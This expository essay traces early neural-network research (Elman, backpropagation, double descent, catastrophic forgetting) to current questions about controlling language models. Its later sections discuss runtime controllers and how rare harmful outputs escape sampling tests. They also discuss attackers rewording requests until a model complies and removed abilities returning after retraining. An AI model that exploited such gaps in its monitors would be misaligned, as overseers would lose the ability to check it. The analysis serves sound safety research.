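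Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) comes closer to modern practice. Elman, a linguist and cognitive scientist, generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and joined them into one long sequence. The network received one word at a time and had to predict the next. It also received a copy of its own hidden activity from the previous step, which gave it a memory of earlier words. It could not predict perfectly, since many words can follow "woman", but it learned which were likely. When Elman compared the network's hidden activity for different words, he found that it separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, even though he had not labelled any of the words.

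Elman's network therefore had the same training objective as today's language models, and its supervision also came from the text itself. It lacked their scale, and it had to compress all earlier input into 150 units, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to each earlier token.

Neither of these early networks gives much reason to expect that modern models can be inspected. According to the Bristol abstract, researchers could see which features the 1985 network had learned and how they interacted because the network was tiny. Hinton, who insists that modern models resemble their 1980s predecessors, also calls it "incredibly risky" to develop such systems for short-term profit.

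### An older ancestor in control theory

Amo Alonso and Pavone trace backpropagation to control theory, where Henry Kelley published a forerunner in 1960. His method was for optimal control, which means choosing a system's controls over time to get the best result by some measure. Kelley's example was a spacecraft with a solar sail that had to get from Earth's orbit to Mars's in the shortest time.

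In a version with separate time steps, let x(k) be the state of the craft at step k, let u(k) be the control setting, and let the next state be x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). The cost J depends on the final state, x(N). The engineer guesses a complete schedule of controls and simulates the flight forward. The next task is to find λ(k), the rate at which the cost changes with the state at step k. This is easy to compute at the end of the flight, and each earlier value follows from the one after it:

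λ(k) = λ(k+1) · ∂f/∂x(k)

The effect of each control setting on the cost is then

∂J/∂u(k) = λ(k+1) · ∂f/∂u(k)

The engineer changes the whole schedule slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. If we replace time steps with layers and control settings with weights, this is backpropagation followed by gradient descent. In the two-weight network we trained by hand in the first section, λ is −0.5 at the output and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 at the hidden unit. The effects of the two weights are therefore −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 and −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, as before.

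A network trained by a control method is not necessarily a controlled system. Kelley knew the equations of motion, and the quantity he minimized, the length of the trip, was what he cared about. Training controls a network's weights, and its goal is a low loss on the training examples, which developers are good at reaching. The calculation does not include how the finished model behaves in situations outside those examples. In a related argument, Amo Alonso and Pavone say that adjusting weights cannot by itself certify behaviour that depends on circumstances nobody listed in advance. They want controllers that measure and correct a model while it runs.

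### When does an early finding still apply?

Descent from the networks of the 1980s doesn't by itself show that today's models are easy or hard to control. Airliners descend from wood-and-canvas biplanes, and they still stall when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, because stalls result from how air flows over a wing. But the materials have changed, so an airliner can't be repaired with canvas and glue.

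A finding about early networks carries over to modern systems if its cause is still present in them and researchers have either confirmed it at modern scale or proved it without assumptions about network size.

Some findings about the networks of the 1980s carry over easily to today's models. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. The middle layer of the family-tree network has twelve units, so it can be arranged in 12! = 479,001,600 equivalent ways. The same is true of layers of any size, so there is no reason to expect a particular feature to appear in the same place when the same design is trained again from a new random start.

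Hopfield's limit on the number of stored patterns does not carry over to today's language models, because it came from his formula for calculating the weights, which they do not use. Pomerleau's warning signal for unfamiliar roads does not carry over either, because it relied on a network with very few hidden units.

Modern networks still share weights among items, so they inherit the cause of the interference seen in the example of the apes and onions. Only experiments can show how much damage this interference does in a network with a trillion weights.

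In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three threshold units is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The theorem is still true, but it matters less than it seems to because it concerns the worst possible sets of examples, and people seldom want to train networks on those.

### Doubts about toy problems and local minima

People have been extrapolating from small networks to large ones since the 1980s, and their record is poor. In a new epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert doubted that backpropagation's successes on small, artificial problems would carry over to large ones. They complained that enthusiasts had mistaken "merely a particular way to compute a gradient" for a new kind of learning. A few years later, Minsky told the sociologist Mikel Olazaran that the method "cannot learn anything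 difficult".

An experiment by Rumelhart and colleagues gave grounds for concern. They trained a network with two hidden units to recognise whether a row of six on–off inputs was symmetrical. The network learned an elegant solution in which the weights on each side of the middle had the ratio 1:2:4, so that only a symmetrical row would cancel out. For a row of 40 inputs, the same solution needs weights ranging from 1 to 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Someone who saw only the six-input network would have had no hint of this. Training was also slow, taking 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows.

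*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported that the method scaled "far better than one would expect" from the results on smaller, artificial problems. Training on real digits took only 30 passes through 9,840 images. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a faster version of backpropagation, but they attributed most of the speed to redundancy in the data. Handwritten 7s have a lot in common, whereas changing a single input can make a symmetrical row asymmetrical.

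Minsky and Papert were right that results on toy problems are weak evidence about large ones, but they wrongly assumed that the large problems would be harder in the same way.

The fear of local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck although better settings exist elsewhere, has a similar history. In a 1990s interview for the oral history *Talking Nets*, Hinton recalled that he at first thought backpropagation hardly worth investigating because it was bound to get stuck in one. A few extra connections usually solved the problem, and Rumelhart and colleagues suggested that this was because each connection adds a dimension, and the new dimensions provide paths around the barriers.

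A point where the loss has zero slope in every direction is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, such a point would be a minimum about once in 1,000 times in ten dimensions, and about once in 10³⁰ times in 100 dimensions. The directions are not really independent, and upward curves become more common as the loss gets lower. But Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014, from theory and experiments, that the usual obstacle in large networks is a saddle point, from which at least one direction still leads down. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

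A large network has many paths to a low loss, so training can nearly always reach one. This helps in shaping the network's behavior, but the paths lead to many different sets of weights with equally low loss, and these may behave differently on inputs outside the training data.

### Why large networks were supposed to fail

The most influential rule of the period was meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Le Cun and colleagues stated the rule as a design principle: minimise the number of free parameters without reducing the network's power too much. They wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough to recognise digits would have far too many parameters to generalise correctly.

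Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters, because many connections shared a weight. In one layer, 576 units used the same 26 parameters to detect one feature in different parts of the image. The group had started from a design with four times as many parameters and pruned it with Optimal Brain Damage, a technique that removes the weights that seem to affect the loss least.

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat gave the standard explanation of the rule in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a different sample of data. Leaving aside noise that nobody could predict, its average squared error on a new case has two parts. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the right answer, and the variance measures how much the predictions jump around from one sample to the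 next:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10, and we train each of three networks on three samples.

| Network | Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too rigid | 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| In between | 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Too flexible | 6, 10, 14 | 0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

A bigger network is more flexible, so the error should fall as the network grows and then rise again, with the best size somewhere in between.

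The arithmetic is correct for a network of any size, but it does not include the assumption that variance keeps rising with size. There were early signs that this assumption was wrong. In a 2018 book, Terrence Sejnowski recalled that people had warned him that NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text, was sure to overfit because it had 18,629 weights. It generalised well. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could learn random labels for their training pictures, so the networks had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. They still generalised when trained on the true labels.

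### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a fuller account, which they called double descent, in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019). As a network grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as the old account predicts. The error peaks at about the size where the network can only just fit every training example, then falls again, often below the earlier minimum.

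In one experiment with single-hidden-layer networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which matched the number of target values (ten for each image). By that measure, the 1989 digit reader had too few parameters to reach the peak, with 9,760 for 72,910 target values. The measure is only a rough guide, since Karpathy got a network of that size to classify every training image correctly after changing the loss.

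A small example shows why the error can peak and then fall. Two gauges measure the same quantity, and a network has to work out the true value from their readings. In the only training example, the true value is 1, but gauge A reads 0.1 because of a fault, and gauge B reads 1.

A network that uses only gauge A has one weight, and only a weight of 10 fits the one example. The next day both gauges read 1 and the true value is 1, but the network outputs 10.

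A network that uses both gauges has two weights, a and b, and any pair with 0.1a + b = 1 fits the example. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the pair closest to zero, which is a ≈ 0.10 and b ≈ 0.99. The next day the network answers about 1.09. The additional weight makes the network more accurate because it can now fit the faulty reading without an extreme setting.

The improvement depends on where training starts. If a starts at 5 instead of 0, gradient descent goes to a ≈ 5.05 and b ≈ 0.50. This also fits the training example perfectly, but the next day's answer is about 5.5. When a network has more parameters than the examples can determine, its behaviour on new cases also depends on the starting point and the details of the training procedure. Developers can influence these, but few could predict which behaviour a given choice will produce.

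Double descent was partly known before 2019. Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that F. Vallet and colleagues had published a curve with such a peak in 1989, for a simple linear method, and that physicists had analysed similar curves soon afterwards. In the 1990s, Peter Bartlett proved that a network's ability to generalise can depend on the size of its weights rather than their number. Yet the rule that large networks overfit persisted, because few people had the computers to train networks far beyond the peak, and networks just short of it behaved as the rule predicted.

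In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in modern deep image networks and in transformers for translation. They found that near the peak in test error, more training data can make a network worse, and that penalizing large weights can flatten or remove the peak.

The language model Kimi K2 saw about 15 tokens per parameter during pretraining, so that stage was not an obvious case of too many parameters for too little data. Post-training is different, because developers typically adjust a huge network with a comparatively small set of examples. This is the same situation as with the two gauges, except that the starting weights come from pretraining instead of being zero or random.

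### The end of small networks as a safeguard

Keeping a network small was once the accepted protection against overfitting, and it also made the network easier to control. Six hidden units are few enough to study one by one. The five hidden units in ALVINN's later version could represent little besides roads, and Pomerleau's warning signal worked because of this limit. Engineers did not have to weigh these benefits against accuracy, because they believed that accuracy also required a small network.

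Other parts of the early approach remain in use. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* recommended building knowledge of the task into the network's design, and transformers still do this by applying the same weights at every position in a text. Rumelhart and colleagues shrank the weights of the family-tree network after each training step to make them easier to read, and developers now use this technique, called weight decay, to help large networks generalise. But these measures constrain the weights without limiting how many there are.

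Once it was clear that bigger networks generalise better, the main technical reason for limiting their size disappeared, and the cost of running them became the biggest constraint. A developer who keeps a network small today so that people can inspect it has to accept a less capable model.

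## Can inputs steer a network to any chosen output?

Once a network is too large to study unit by unit, the most obvious way left to control it is through its inputs. Most chatbot users have no other way, because they cannot change the network's weights. Formal controllability is a much stricter standard for this control than the success rates Hopfield measured.

In 1997 two mathematicians proved that a large class of neural networks meets this standard. Since 2023 researchers have asked whether language models meet it too, with much less encouraging results.

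### States, inputs and reachable sets

A system's state is everything about its present condition that affects what it does next. For a car moving slowly around an empty car park, the state is roughly its position and the direction it faces. The inputs are what the driver can vary, such as the steering wheel and pedals. The output is whatever someone chooses to measure, which may be the whole state or part of it, such as the car's position.

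The reachable set contains all the outputs that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from a given starting state. Formal controllability is a stronger property, which requires that suitable inputs can take the system from any starting state to any target. A car is controllable in this sense. Although it cannot move directly sideways, a driver can shift it a metre to the left, facing the same way, by going forward and back with the wheel turned differently. A train is not controllable, because its driver cannot steer it off the track.

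The definition requires only that suitable inputs exist. They may be hard to find or take a very long time to work, and the system need not stay at the target once it gets there.

### How one input can steer a thousand units

In the 1990s, engineers used recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, for tasks such as recognising speech and controlling robot arms. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of this kind that change continuously over time:

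dx/dt = tanh(Ax + Bu)

Here x lists the activities of the units and u lists the inputs. The state matrix A holds the weights between units, and the input matrix B holds the weights from the inputs to the units. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so each activity's rate of change stays between −1 and 1.

Each row of B holds the input weights of one unit. The theorem is that such a network is controllable for every A, as long as no row of B is all zeros and no two rows are equal or exact opposites. If the network has a single input, every unit's input weight must be nonzero and no two may have the same absolute value. Weights picked at random from a continuous range almost always satisfy this. So one input is enough to steer a thousand units to any combination of activities, and the network stays controllable whatever values training gives the weights between the units.

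The smallest interesting case has two units, one input and no connections between the units, so A is zero. If both input weights are 1, both activities change at the rate tanh(u), so the difference between them stays constant. If one unit starts at 2 and the other at 5, no input can make them equal.

Now let the input weights be 1 and 2, so the activities change at the rates tanh(u) and tanh(2u). A weak input moves the second unit almost twice as fast as the first, whereas a strong input moves both at close to the top speed of 1. This allows a manoeuvre like the driver's. To raise the second unit by 1 and leave the first where it was, apply a weak positive input and then a strong negative one:

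| Input | Duration | Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.54 | +1.64 | +2.70 |
| −2 | 1.70 | −1.64 | −1.70 |
| Total | 5.24 | 0 | +1.00 |

Reversing the signs of the inputs lowers the second unit instead, and other combinations move the first unit alone, so inputs can take the pair anywhere. This works only because the tanh curve bends. If the units responded in proportion to their input, the second would always move twice as far as the first, and the pair would stay on a straight line.

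The theorem does not limit how long the steering takes. With input weights of 1 and 2, an input can change the difference between the two units by 1 in a little over three units of time. With weights of 1 and 1.001, the theorem's condition still holds, but the same change takes more than 2,200 units of time.

Two years later, in *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sontag and Qiao showed that the condition on B is sufficient for controllability but not necessary. For example, two units with equal input weights are still controllable if each feeds back on itself with a different weight. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for a stronger property, in which inputs can move the network between any two neighbouring states without a long detour. They expected an exact test for ordinary controllability to be very hard to find for larger networks that violate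 the condition.

None of this work was about preventing a network from doing harm. Sontag and Sussmann explained in a 1997 report for the US Air Force, *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, that controllability helps to decide whether a recurrent network has redundant internal states. *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (2024) draws on the theory from the 1990s and on research into stimulating brain networks.

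### Why the theorem does not cover language models

The 1997 theorem depends on being able to vary the input smoothly, for as long as necessary, so it doesn't prove that people can steer any neural network however they like. In the example above, the input could have been 0.51 instead of 0.5, but a prompt consists of tokens, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Prompts also have a maximum length.

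The targets also differ, since the theorem concerns the activities of units, while a chatbot user wants a particular text or kind of text. A transformer also does not follow Sontag and Sussmann's equation. It essentially carries forward the text so far from one token to the next, so researchers who apply control theory to language models usually treat that text as the state.

Simple counting shows that a language model cannot be controllable over all possible texts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one reply. There are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 50,000¹¹ replies of eleven tokens. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 50,000 of the eleven-token replies. Nearly all possible replies are gibberish, though, so this argument does not settle whether prompts can produce every reply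 people care about.

### An early answer for chatbots

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues restricted the question to meaningful text in *Taming AI Bots* (2023). They started from an incident in early 2023, when access to a popular chatbot became more limited after users coaxed it into spooky or outrageous statements. They asked whether a user could lead a chatbot into any "state of mind", and whether its designers could prevent that.

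"Taming AI Bots" counts a sentence as meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces of text on the internet. It defines a meaning as a group of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. A model that picks its tokens partly at random can express any meaning with some tiny probability, so the paper calls a model controllable only if, for any desired meaning, some prompt leads to it almost certainly. It concludes that chatbots meet this standard.

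The paper brought the question of controllability to chatbots but did not settle it, because its argument assumes much of what it is meant to show. The argument rests on a postulate that, in a well-trained model, the meanings of prompts and replies match one to one, so that skilled prompting can elicit any reply. Soatto and colleagues called this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and noted that nobody could test it at the scale required. Their experiments addressed a different assumption, that a language model can judge the meaning of complete sentences, and compared models' judgments with human preferences.

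### Testing for control by sampling

*GenCtrl* (2026), by Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple and two universities, measures controllability instead of postulating it. The paper treats a conversation as a control system whose starting state is the opening text. At each turn the user supplies an input, the model replies, and a program gives the reply a numerical score for a property such as length or formality. The reachable set contains every score that some sequence of user inputs can produce from a given opening. The model is controllable over a range of scores if every opening can lead to every score in the range.

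A model can write only a finite number of texts of a given length, so it cannot reach every number between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore accept approximate matches. With a tolerance of 0.1, they divide the range into ten bins and ask which bins the conversation can reach.

They answer this by running many conversations with randomly drawn inputs. Suppose a bin comes up in at least 5% of the conversations that begin with a given opening. One conversation misses this bin with a probability of at most 0.95, and m conversations all miss it with a probability of at most 0.95^m. With ten bins, the chance of overlooking at least one such bin is at most 10 × 0.95^m. In general, with N bins, a minimum probability p and an acceptable failure chance δ, the number of conversations per opening must be at least N and must also satisfy

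m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.0005, this gives 194 conversations.

The procedure then repeats this for k randomly chosen openings and keeps only the bins that every one of them reached. It aims to find the bins that at least a share 1 − α of all possible openings can reach. With α = 0.1, a bin that falls short of this standard survives one random opening with a probability below 0.9, and survives k of them with a probability below 0.9^k. The number of openings must satisfy

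k ≥ log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much these false survivors may add to the result, and δ′ is the chance of exceeding that limit. If both are 0.05, the test needs 57 openings.

The test then takes 57 × 194 = 11,058 conversations, and its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or about 92%. The failure chance for each opening has to be very small because these chances accumulate over 57 openings. With a failure chance of 0.05 per opening, 104 conversations per opening would be enough, but the overall confidence would drop to about 5%. GenCtrl's software searches for the combination of failure chances that needs the fewest conversations.

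The method does not require knowledge of the model's weights or design, so outsiders can use it on a model they can reach only through a website. Cheng and colleagues warn that its guarantees hold only for the chosen openings, inputs and scoring program.

The method can also understate control. A bin that 95% of openings can reach meets the 90% standard, but its chance of staying in the set after all 57 openings may be as low as 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. Cheng and colleagues state that their procedure never drops a bin that belongs in the set, but this is true only of bins that every opening can reach. In a later description of the method, Amo Alonso and Pavone instead keep any bin that at least 90% of the sampled openings reached.

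### Asking for a story that is 25% formal

GenCtrl's main experiment gave three small language models the seemingly easy task of writing a story with a requested level of formality, from 0 to 100%. A separate neural network scored each reply. If the score was off, the next message told the model whether its story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation had up to five turns. The openings were conversation starters unrelated to the request, so they did not make the task harder by conflicting with it.

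Without examples, none of the three models was controllable over the full range within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. The controllable range grew with each turn, but for Gemma3-4B it still covered barely half of the scores after the fifth. When the first request included five short texts labeled with their level of formality, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B became controllable over the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

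For Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, a single turn with five examples worked better than five turns of feedback without examples. The opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B. So the best way to steer a model through its prompt varies between models of similar size.

Feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the target. They often overshot, even though each message told them how far off they were. In a few sample conversations, Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three, usually picked the example closest to the requested level and changed a word or two. When the request was for 25.65%, its first attempt scored 12.27% and its second 25.24%. When the request was for 96.31%, its first attempt scored 99.72%. It then wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", changed the ending to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and finally went back to "at once". These replies were within the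 tolerance of 0.1, but the feedback had hardly brought them any closer to the target.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, without giving them examples. Larger models could reach more of the formality range. But on a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for choosing a level at random. Accuracy improved most between the two smallest models and levelled off at around 4 billion parameters.

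A model can thus reach a wide range of outputs without producing the one the user asked for. In an extreme case, the researchers asked two image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Both could produce every level, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. Users can learn to compensate for a consistent mismatch between request and result, but here the request had so little effect that there was almost nothing to learn.

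A model's results on one task also did not reliably predict its results on another. When asked to write a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B was controllable over 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B over only 7%. For unusual lengths, Qwen3-4B tended to write stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. On the simpler task of naming an even or odd number, Qwen3-4B was perfect. SmolLM3-3B was accurate on average, but it failed the controllability test because its answers depended on how the conversation had started.

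These experiments covered only small models, the largest with about a seventieth as many parameters as Kimi K2. Bigger models may well do better, since the controllable range grew with model size. Still, the results show that researchers need to measure controllability for each model and task, because they can't infer it from the 1997 theorem or from a good average score.

### Correcting a model while it runs

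GenCtrl's inputs were prompts, which a model receives before it generates any text. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose controllers that would also act during generation. They describe four nested processes in which a controller could intervene: the mixing of information between tokens, the passage of activity through the layers, the generation of successive tokens, and the exchange of messages or actions with the outside world.

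Their clearest example acts on the layers. A sensor turns a layer's activity into a single reading, for instance of how negative the text is becoming. Developers build the sensor beforehand by finding weights that predict the labels on example texts. They also set an upper limit for the reading. If the reading goes over the limit, the controller makes the smallest change in activity that brings it back:

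correction = (limit − reading) × w / |w|²

Here w is the list of the sensor's weights and |w|² is the sum of their squares. Suppose a layer has two units, with activities of 3 and 1, and the sensor's weights are 1 and 2. The reading is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and |w|² is 1² + 2² = 5. If the limit is 4, the correction is (4 − 5) × (1, 2) / 5 = (−0.2, −0.4). This changes the activities to 2.8 and 0.6 and the reading to 4. When the reading is within the limit, the controller does nothing.

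This gives language models a measured error, which the 1990s stability proofs for robot arms relied on. In the earlier studies that Amo Alonso and Pavone review, the method made text from Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. It also slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

Correcting the choice of tokens is harder because each correction changes the text that all later tokens depend on. A controller at this level therefore has to plan for all the remaining text. Solving that problem exactly is not feasible for real models, so one recent system, Manta-LM, learns an approximate solution. By the end of generation, its error was about a tenth that of ordinary token-by-token writing.

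Amo Alonso and Pavone describe their framework as "far from being a finished theory". Developers have designed and tested these controllers separately, and nobody has yet combined them into one system. Because the processes are nested, a correction to the choice of tokens changes the text that the layers process next, so a controller acting on the layers may face conditions its designers did not plan for. The controllers can also add to the cost of running the model.

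The layer controller guarantees only that the sensor's reading stays within the limit. If a text is cruel in a way the sensor does not detect, the controller will not correct it. This is a small-scale version of Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose, because the system enforces a proxy for what people want.

Amo Alonso and Pavone consider a model's exchanges with the outside world the hardest process to control. A controller at this level can add a message and observe the model's next action, but it cannot see or set the state of the world that the action affects. It can also intervene only after the model has finished its output. They therefore regard control at this level as the last line of defence.

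### Reachable does not mean safe

It is useful for people to be able to get any level of formality from a chatbot, but dangerous for them to be able to get any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Formal controllability doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it requires only that every target output can be produced by some input. Safety requires that no input, from any user, produces certain outputs. Making a model easier to steer can therefore make it less safe if people with bad intentions can use the same inputs.

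In 2023, Soatto and colleagues argued that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot into any state, but that designers could add safeguards, much as a robot plans its path around obstacles. They described a contest in which the adversary tries to bring the conversation to a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the safeguard is meant to delay this and change harmless replies as little as possible. They did not expect a practical solution for large models without further simplifying assumptions. They also argued that a chatbot has to recognise toxic text to avoid it, so training a model only on clean text could make it easier to steer towards toxic text.

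Sampling tests like GenCtrl's are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. The test described above excludes any output that occurs in fewer than 5% of conversations. A harmful reply that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of never appearing in the 194 conversations from a given opening, but a service that handles a million such conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

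Testers can lower the threshold. Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two bins, safe and unsafe, when a finer division would take too many samples. To be 95% sure of finding any unsafe behaviour that occurs at least once in a million conversations, testers would need about 3.7 million conversations from each opening.

Amo Alonso and Pavone propose that regulators could use such guarantees as certificates, which they say hold however people choose their prompts. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. The formula for the number of conversations works for any way of drawing prompts, but each test covers only the way its testers used. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep rewording a request until the model complies, which is not how the testers drew their prompts.

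## Does new training erase what a network learned before?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. To make a lasting change, developers have to train the model again, which is risky because the same weights store everything the network has learned. Hinton and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that new learning could disturb old learning. In 1989, two psychologists showed that it could erase almost everything the network had learned before.

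If new training overwrites old training, developers can correct a model's unwanted behavior, but whoever trains the model next may overwrite the correction, perhaps without noticing.

### Learning the twos and losing the ones

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to do simple addition. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so consecutive digits, such as 3 and 4, shared two units. The researchers first trained the network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit or a digit to 1, until it made no mistakes. They then trained it only on the 17 corresponding sums with a 2. Only 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 were in both sets.

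*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that one pass through the twos sums cut the network's score on the ones sums from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. By the fifteenth pass, the network got none of the ones right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. When the sums from both sets came in random order, the network learned them all, so it had room for both.

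People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers memorised pairs such as the nonsense syllable "dax" and the word "regal", and then learned new words for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. At the stage where people still remembered about half of the first list, the network remembered almost none of it. Changing the number of hidden units, the step size or the length of the first stage of training did not solve the problem, and neither did freezing some of the weights.

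*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported similar results with a different task. Ratcliff trained networks to reproduce each item and used the quality of the copy to judge recognition. When the networks were trained on items one after another, they quickly lost even well-learned ones. They also did not steadily improve at telling trained items from new ones, and sometimes got worse as they learned more. One likely reason is that a network that is good at copying can also copy items it has never seen.

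### How one lesson damages another

A single unit with three inputs is enough to show the cause. The unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Its weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 0).

We now train it to output −1 for the input (0, 1, 1). Its current output is 0.5, which is 1.5 too high. Gradient descent lowers the two weights whose inputs are 1 equally until the output is −1, so each falls by 0.75. The weights are now 0.5, −0.25 and −0.75, and the output for the first input has dropped from 1 to 0.25. If the new input had been (0, 0, 1), only the third weight would have changed, and the output for the first input would have stayed at 1.

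In general, let x be the old input, z the new one, and e the correction that the new answer needs. Teaching the new answer changes the old one by

e × (x · z) / (z · z)

Here x · z measures the overlap between the two inputs and is the sum of their products at each position. In the example, e is −1.5, the overlap is 1 and z · z is 2, which gives −0.75.

The formula shows that an old answer is safe if the new input doesn't overlap with the old one, or if the network already gets the new item nearly right. In a network with hidden layers, overlap in the hidden activity matters most. French similarly argued in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* that forgetting is worst when the hidden-layer overlap and the error are both large.

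French tried to reduce the overlap by training networks to use only a few highly active hidden units for each item. This worked for small sets of items, but larger sets needed more distinct patterns than so few active units could form. Removing overlap can also make a network worse at generalising, because it generalises through overlap, as in the example of the apes and onions.

Alternating between the two lessons avoids most of the damage. Reteaching the first answer and then the second reduces the error on the first from 0.75 to about 0.19, and another round reduces it to about 0.05. The weights approach 1, 0 and −1, which give the right answer to both inputs. These weights were possible from the start, but nothing in training on the second input alone favored them.

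### Forgotten, or only hidden?

Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected that the addition network had not really lost the ones. They repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set and none in common. The average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five.

Hetherington and Seidenberg then borrowed a measure that Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory in the 1880s. If people relearn a forgotten list faster than they learn a comparable new one, they must have kept some trace of it. Ebbinghaus called this speed-up "savings". The researchers took a network that had learned the ones and then the twos, and retrained it on a mixture of ones and threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five.

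These figures overstate the savings. Over the first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never practised, as on the ones. Much of the quick recovery therefore came from what it had learned about addition in general. The network did better on the ones only when training continued to 25 passes. That difference was statistically clear, and it did not appear in a fresh network trained on both sets from the start. Later researchers found networks that kept much less of the old material.

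The order of training mattered a lot. When Hetherington and Seidenberg phased in new sums while phasing out old ones, as arithmetic books do, the network still got 91% of the sums involving 1 right after 2,730 trials on other sums. They acknowledged that toy problems, including their own, were a poor basis for general principles.

Old knowledge can also come back without direct practice. In 1987 Hinton and David Plaut showed that after new learning had blurred a set of associations, rehearsing a few of them could restore the rest. For example, suppose a single unit has weights 0, 1 and 0, so it answers 1 to both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Training it to answer 0 to (0, 1, 0) lowers the middle weight to 0, which changes both answers to 0. If we retrain only the first answer, the first two weights rise to 0.5, which also raises the second answer to 0.5.

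This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove an ability from a network. The network might fail a test of that ability after training, but the addition network also failed such a test. To find out whether the ability is gone, the tester has to measure how quickly it returns.

### Why prior learning protects a network

McCloskey and Cohen's network started from random weights, whereas people bring prior knowledge to a new subject. Someone who meets the word "glint" for the first time already knows how English spelling works. In 1993 Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington tested whether such knowledge made a difference by training a network on a large body of items before teaching it new items of the same type. French, who summarised the work for a conference workshop, reported that this pretraining could virtually eliminate the interference.

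Prior training can reduce both parts of the formula. If a new word follows familiar spelling rules, a trained network already comes close to the right pronunciation, so the error is small. Hetherington also found that prior knowledge made the network encode new items with less overlap between them. This protection depends on how relevant the earlier material is, since knowing English spelling would not help anyone learn random telephone numbers.

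Modern pretraining gives a network a great deal of prior learning. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image networks on about 14 million pictures in 26,000 categories. They then taught each network to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, followed by dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Learning the second group lowered accuracy on the first by about 6.5 percentage points in a network with 5.7 million parameters, and by less than half a point in one with 86.7 million. In an earlier study, a network without pretraining lost nearly 40 points.

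The larger networks also forgot little over a longer series of tasks. One learned ten groups of ten categories in turn and lost an average of only 1.8 points on each. Most of the tests were easier because each task had its own output units, but the networks also resisted forgetting when all tasks shared outputs.

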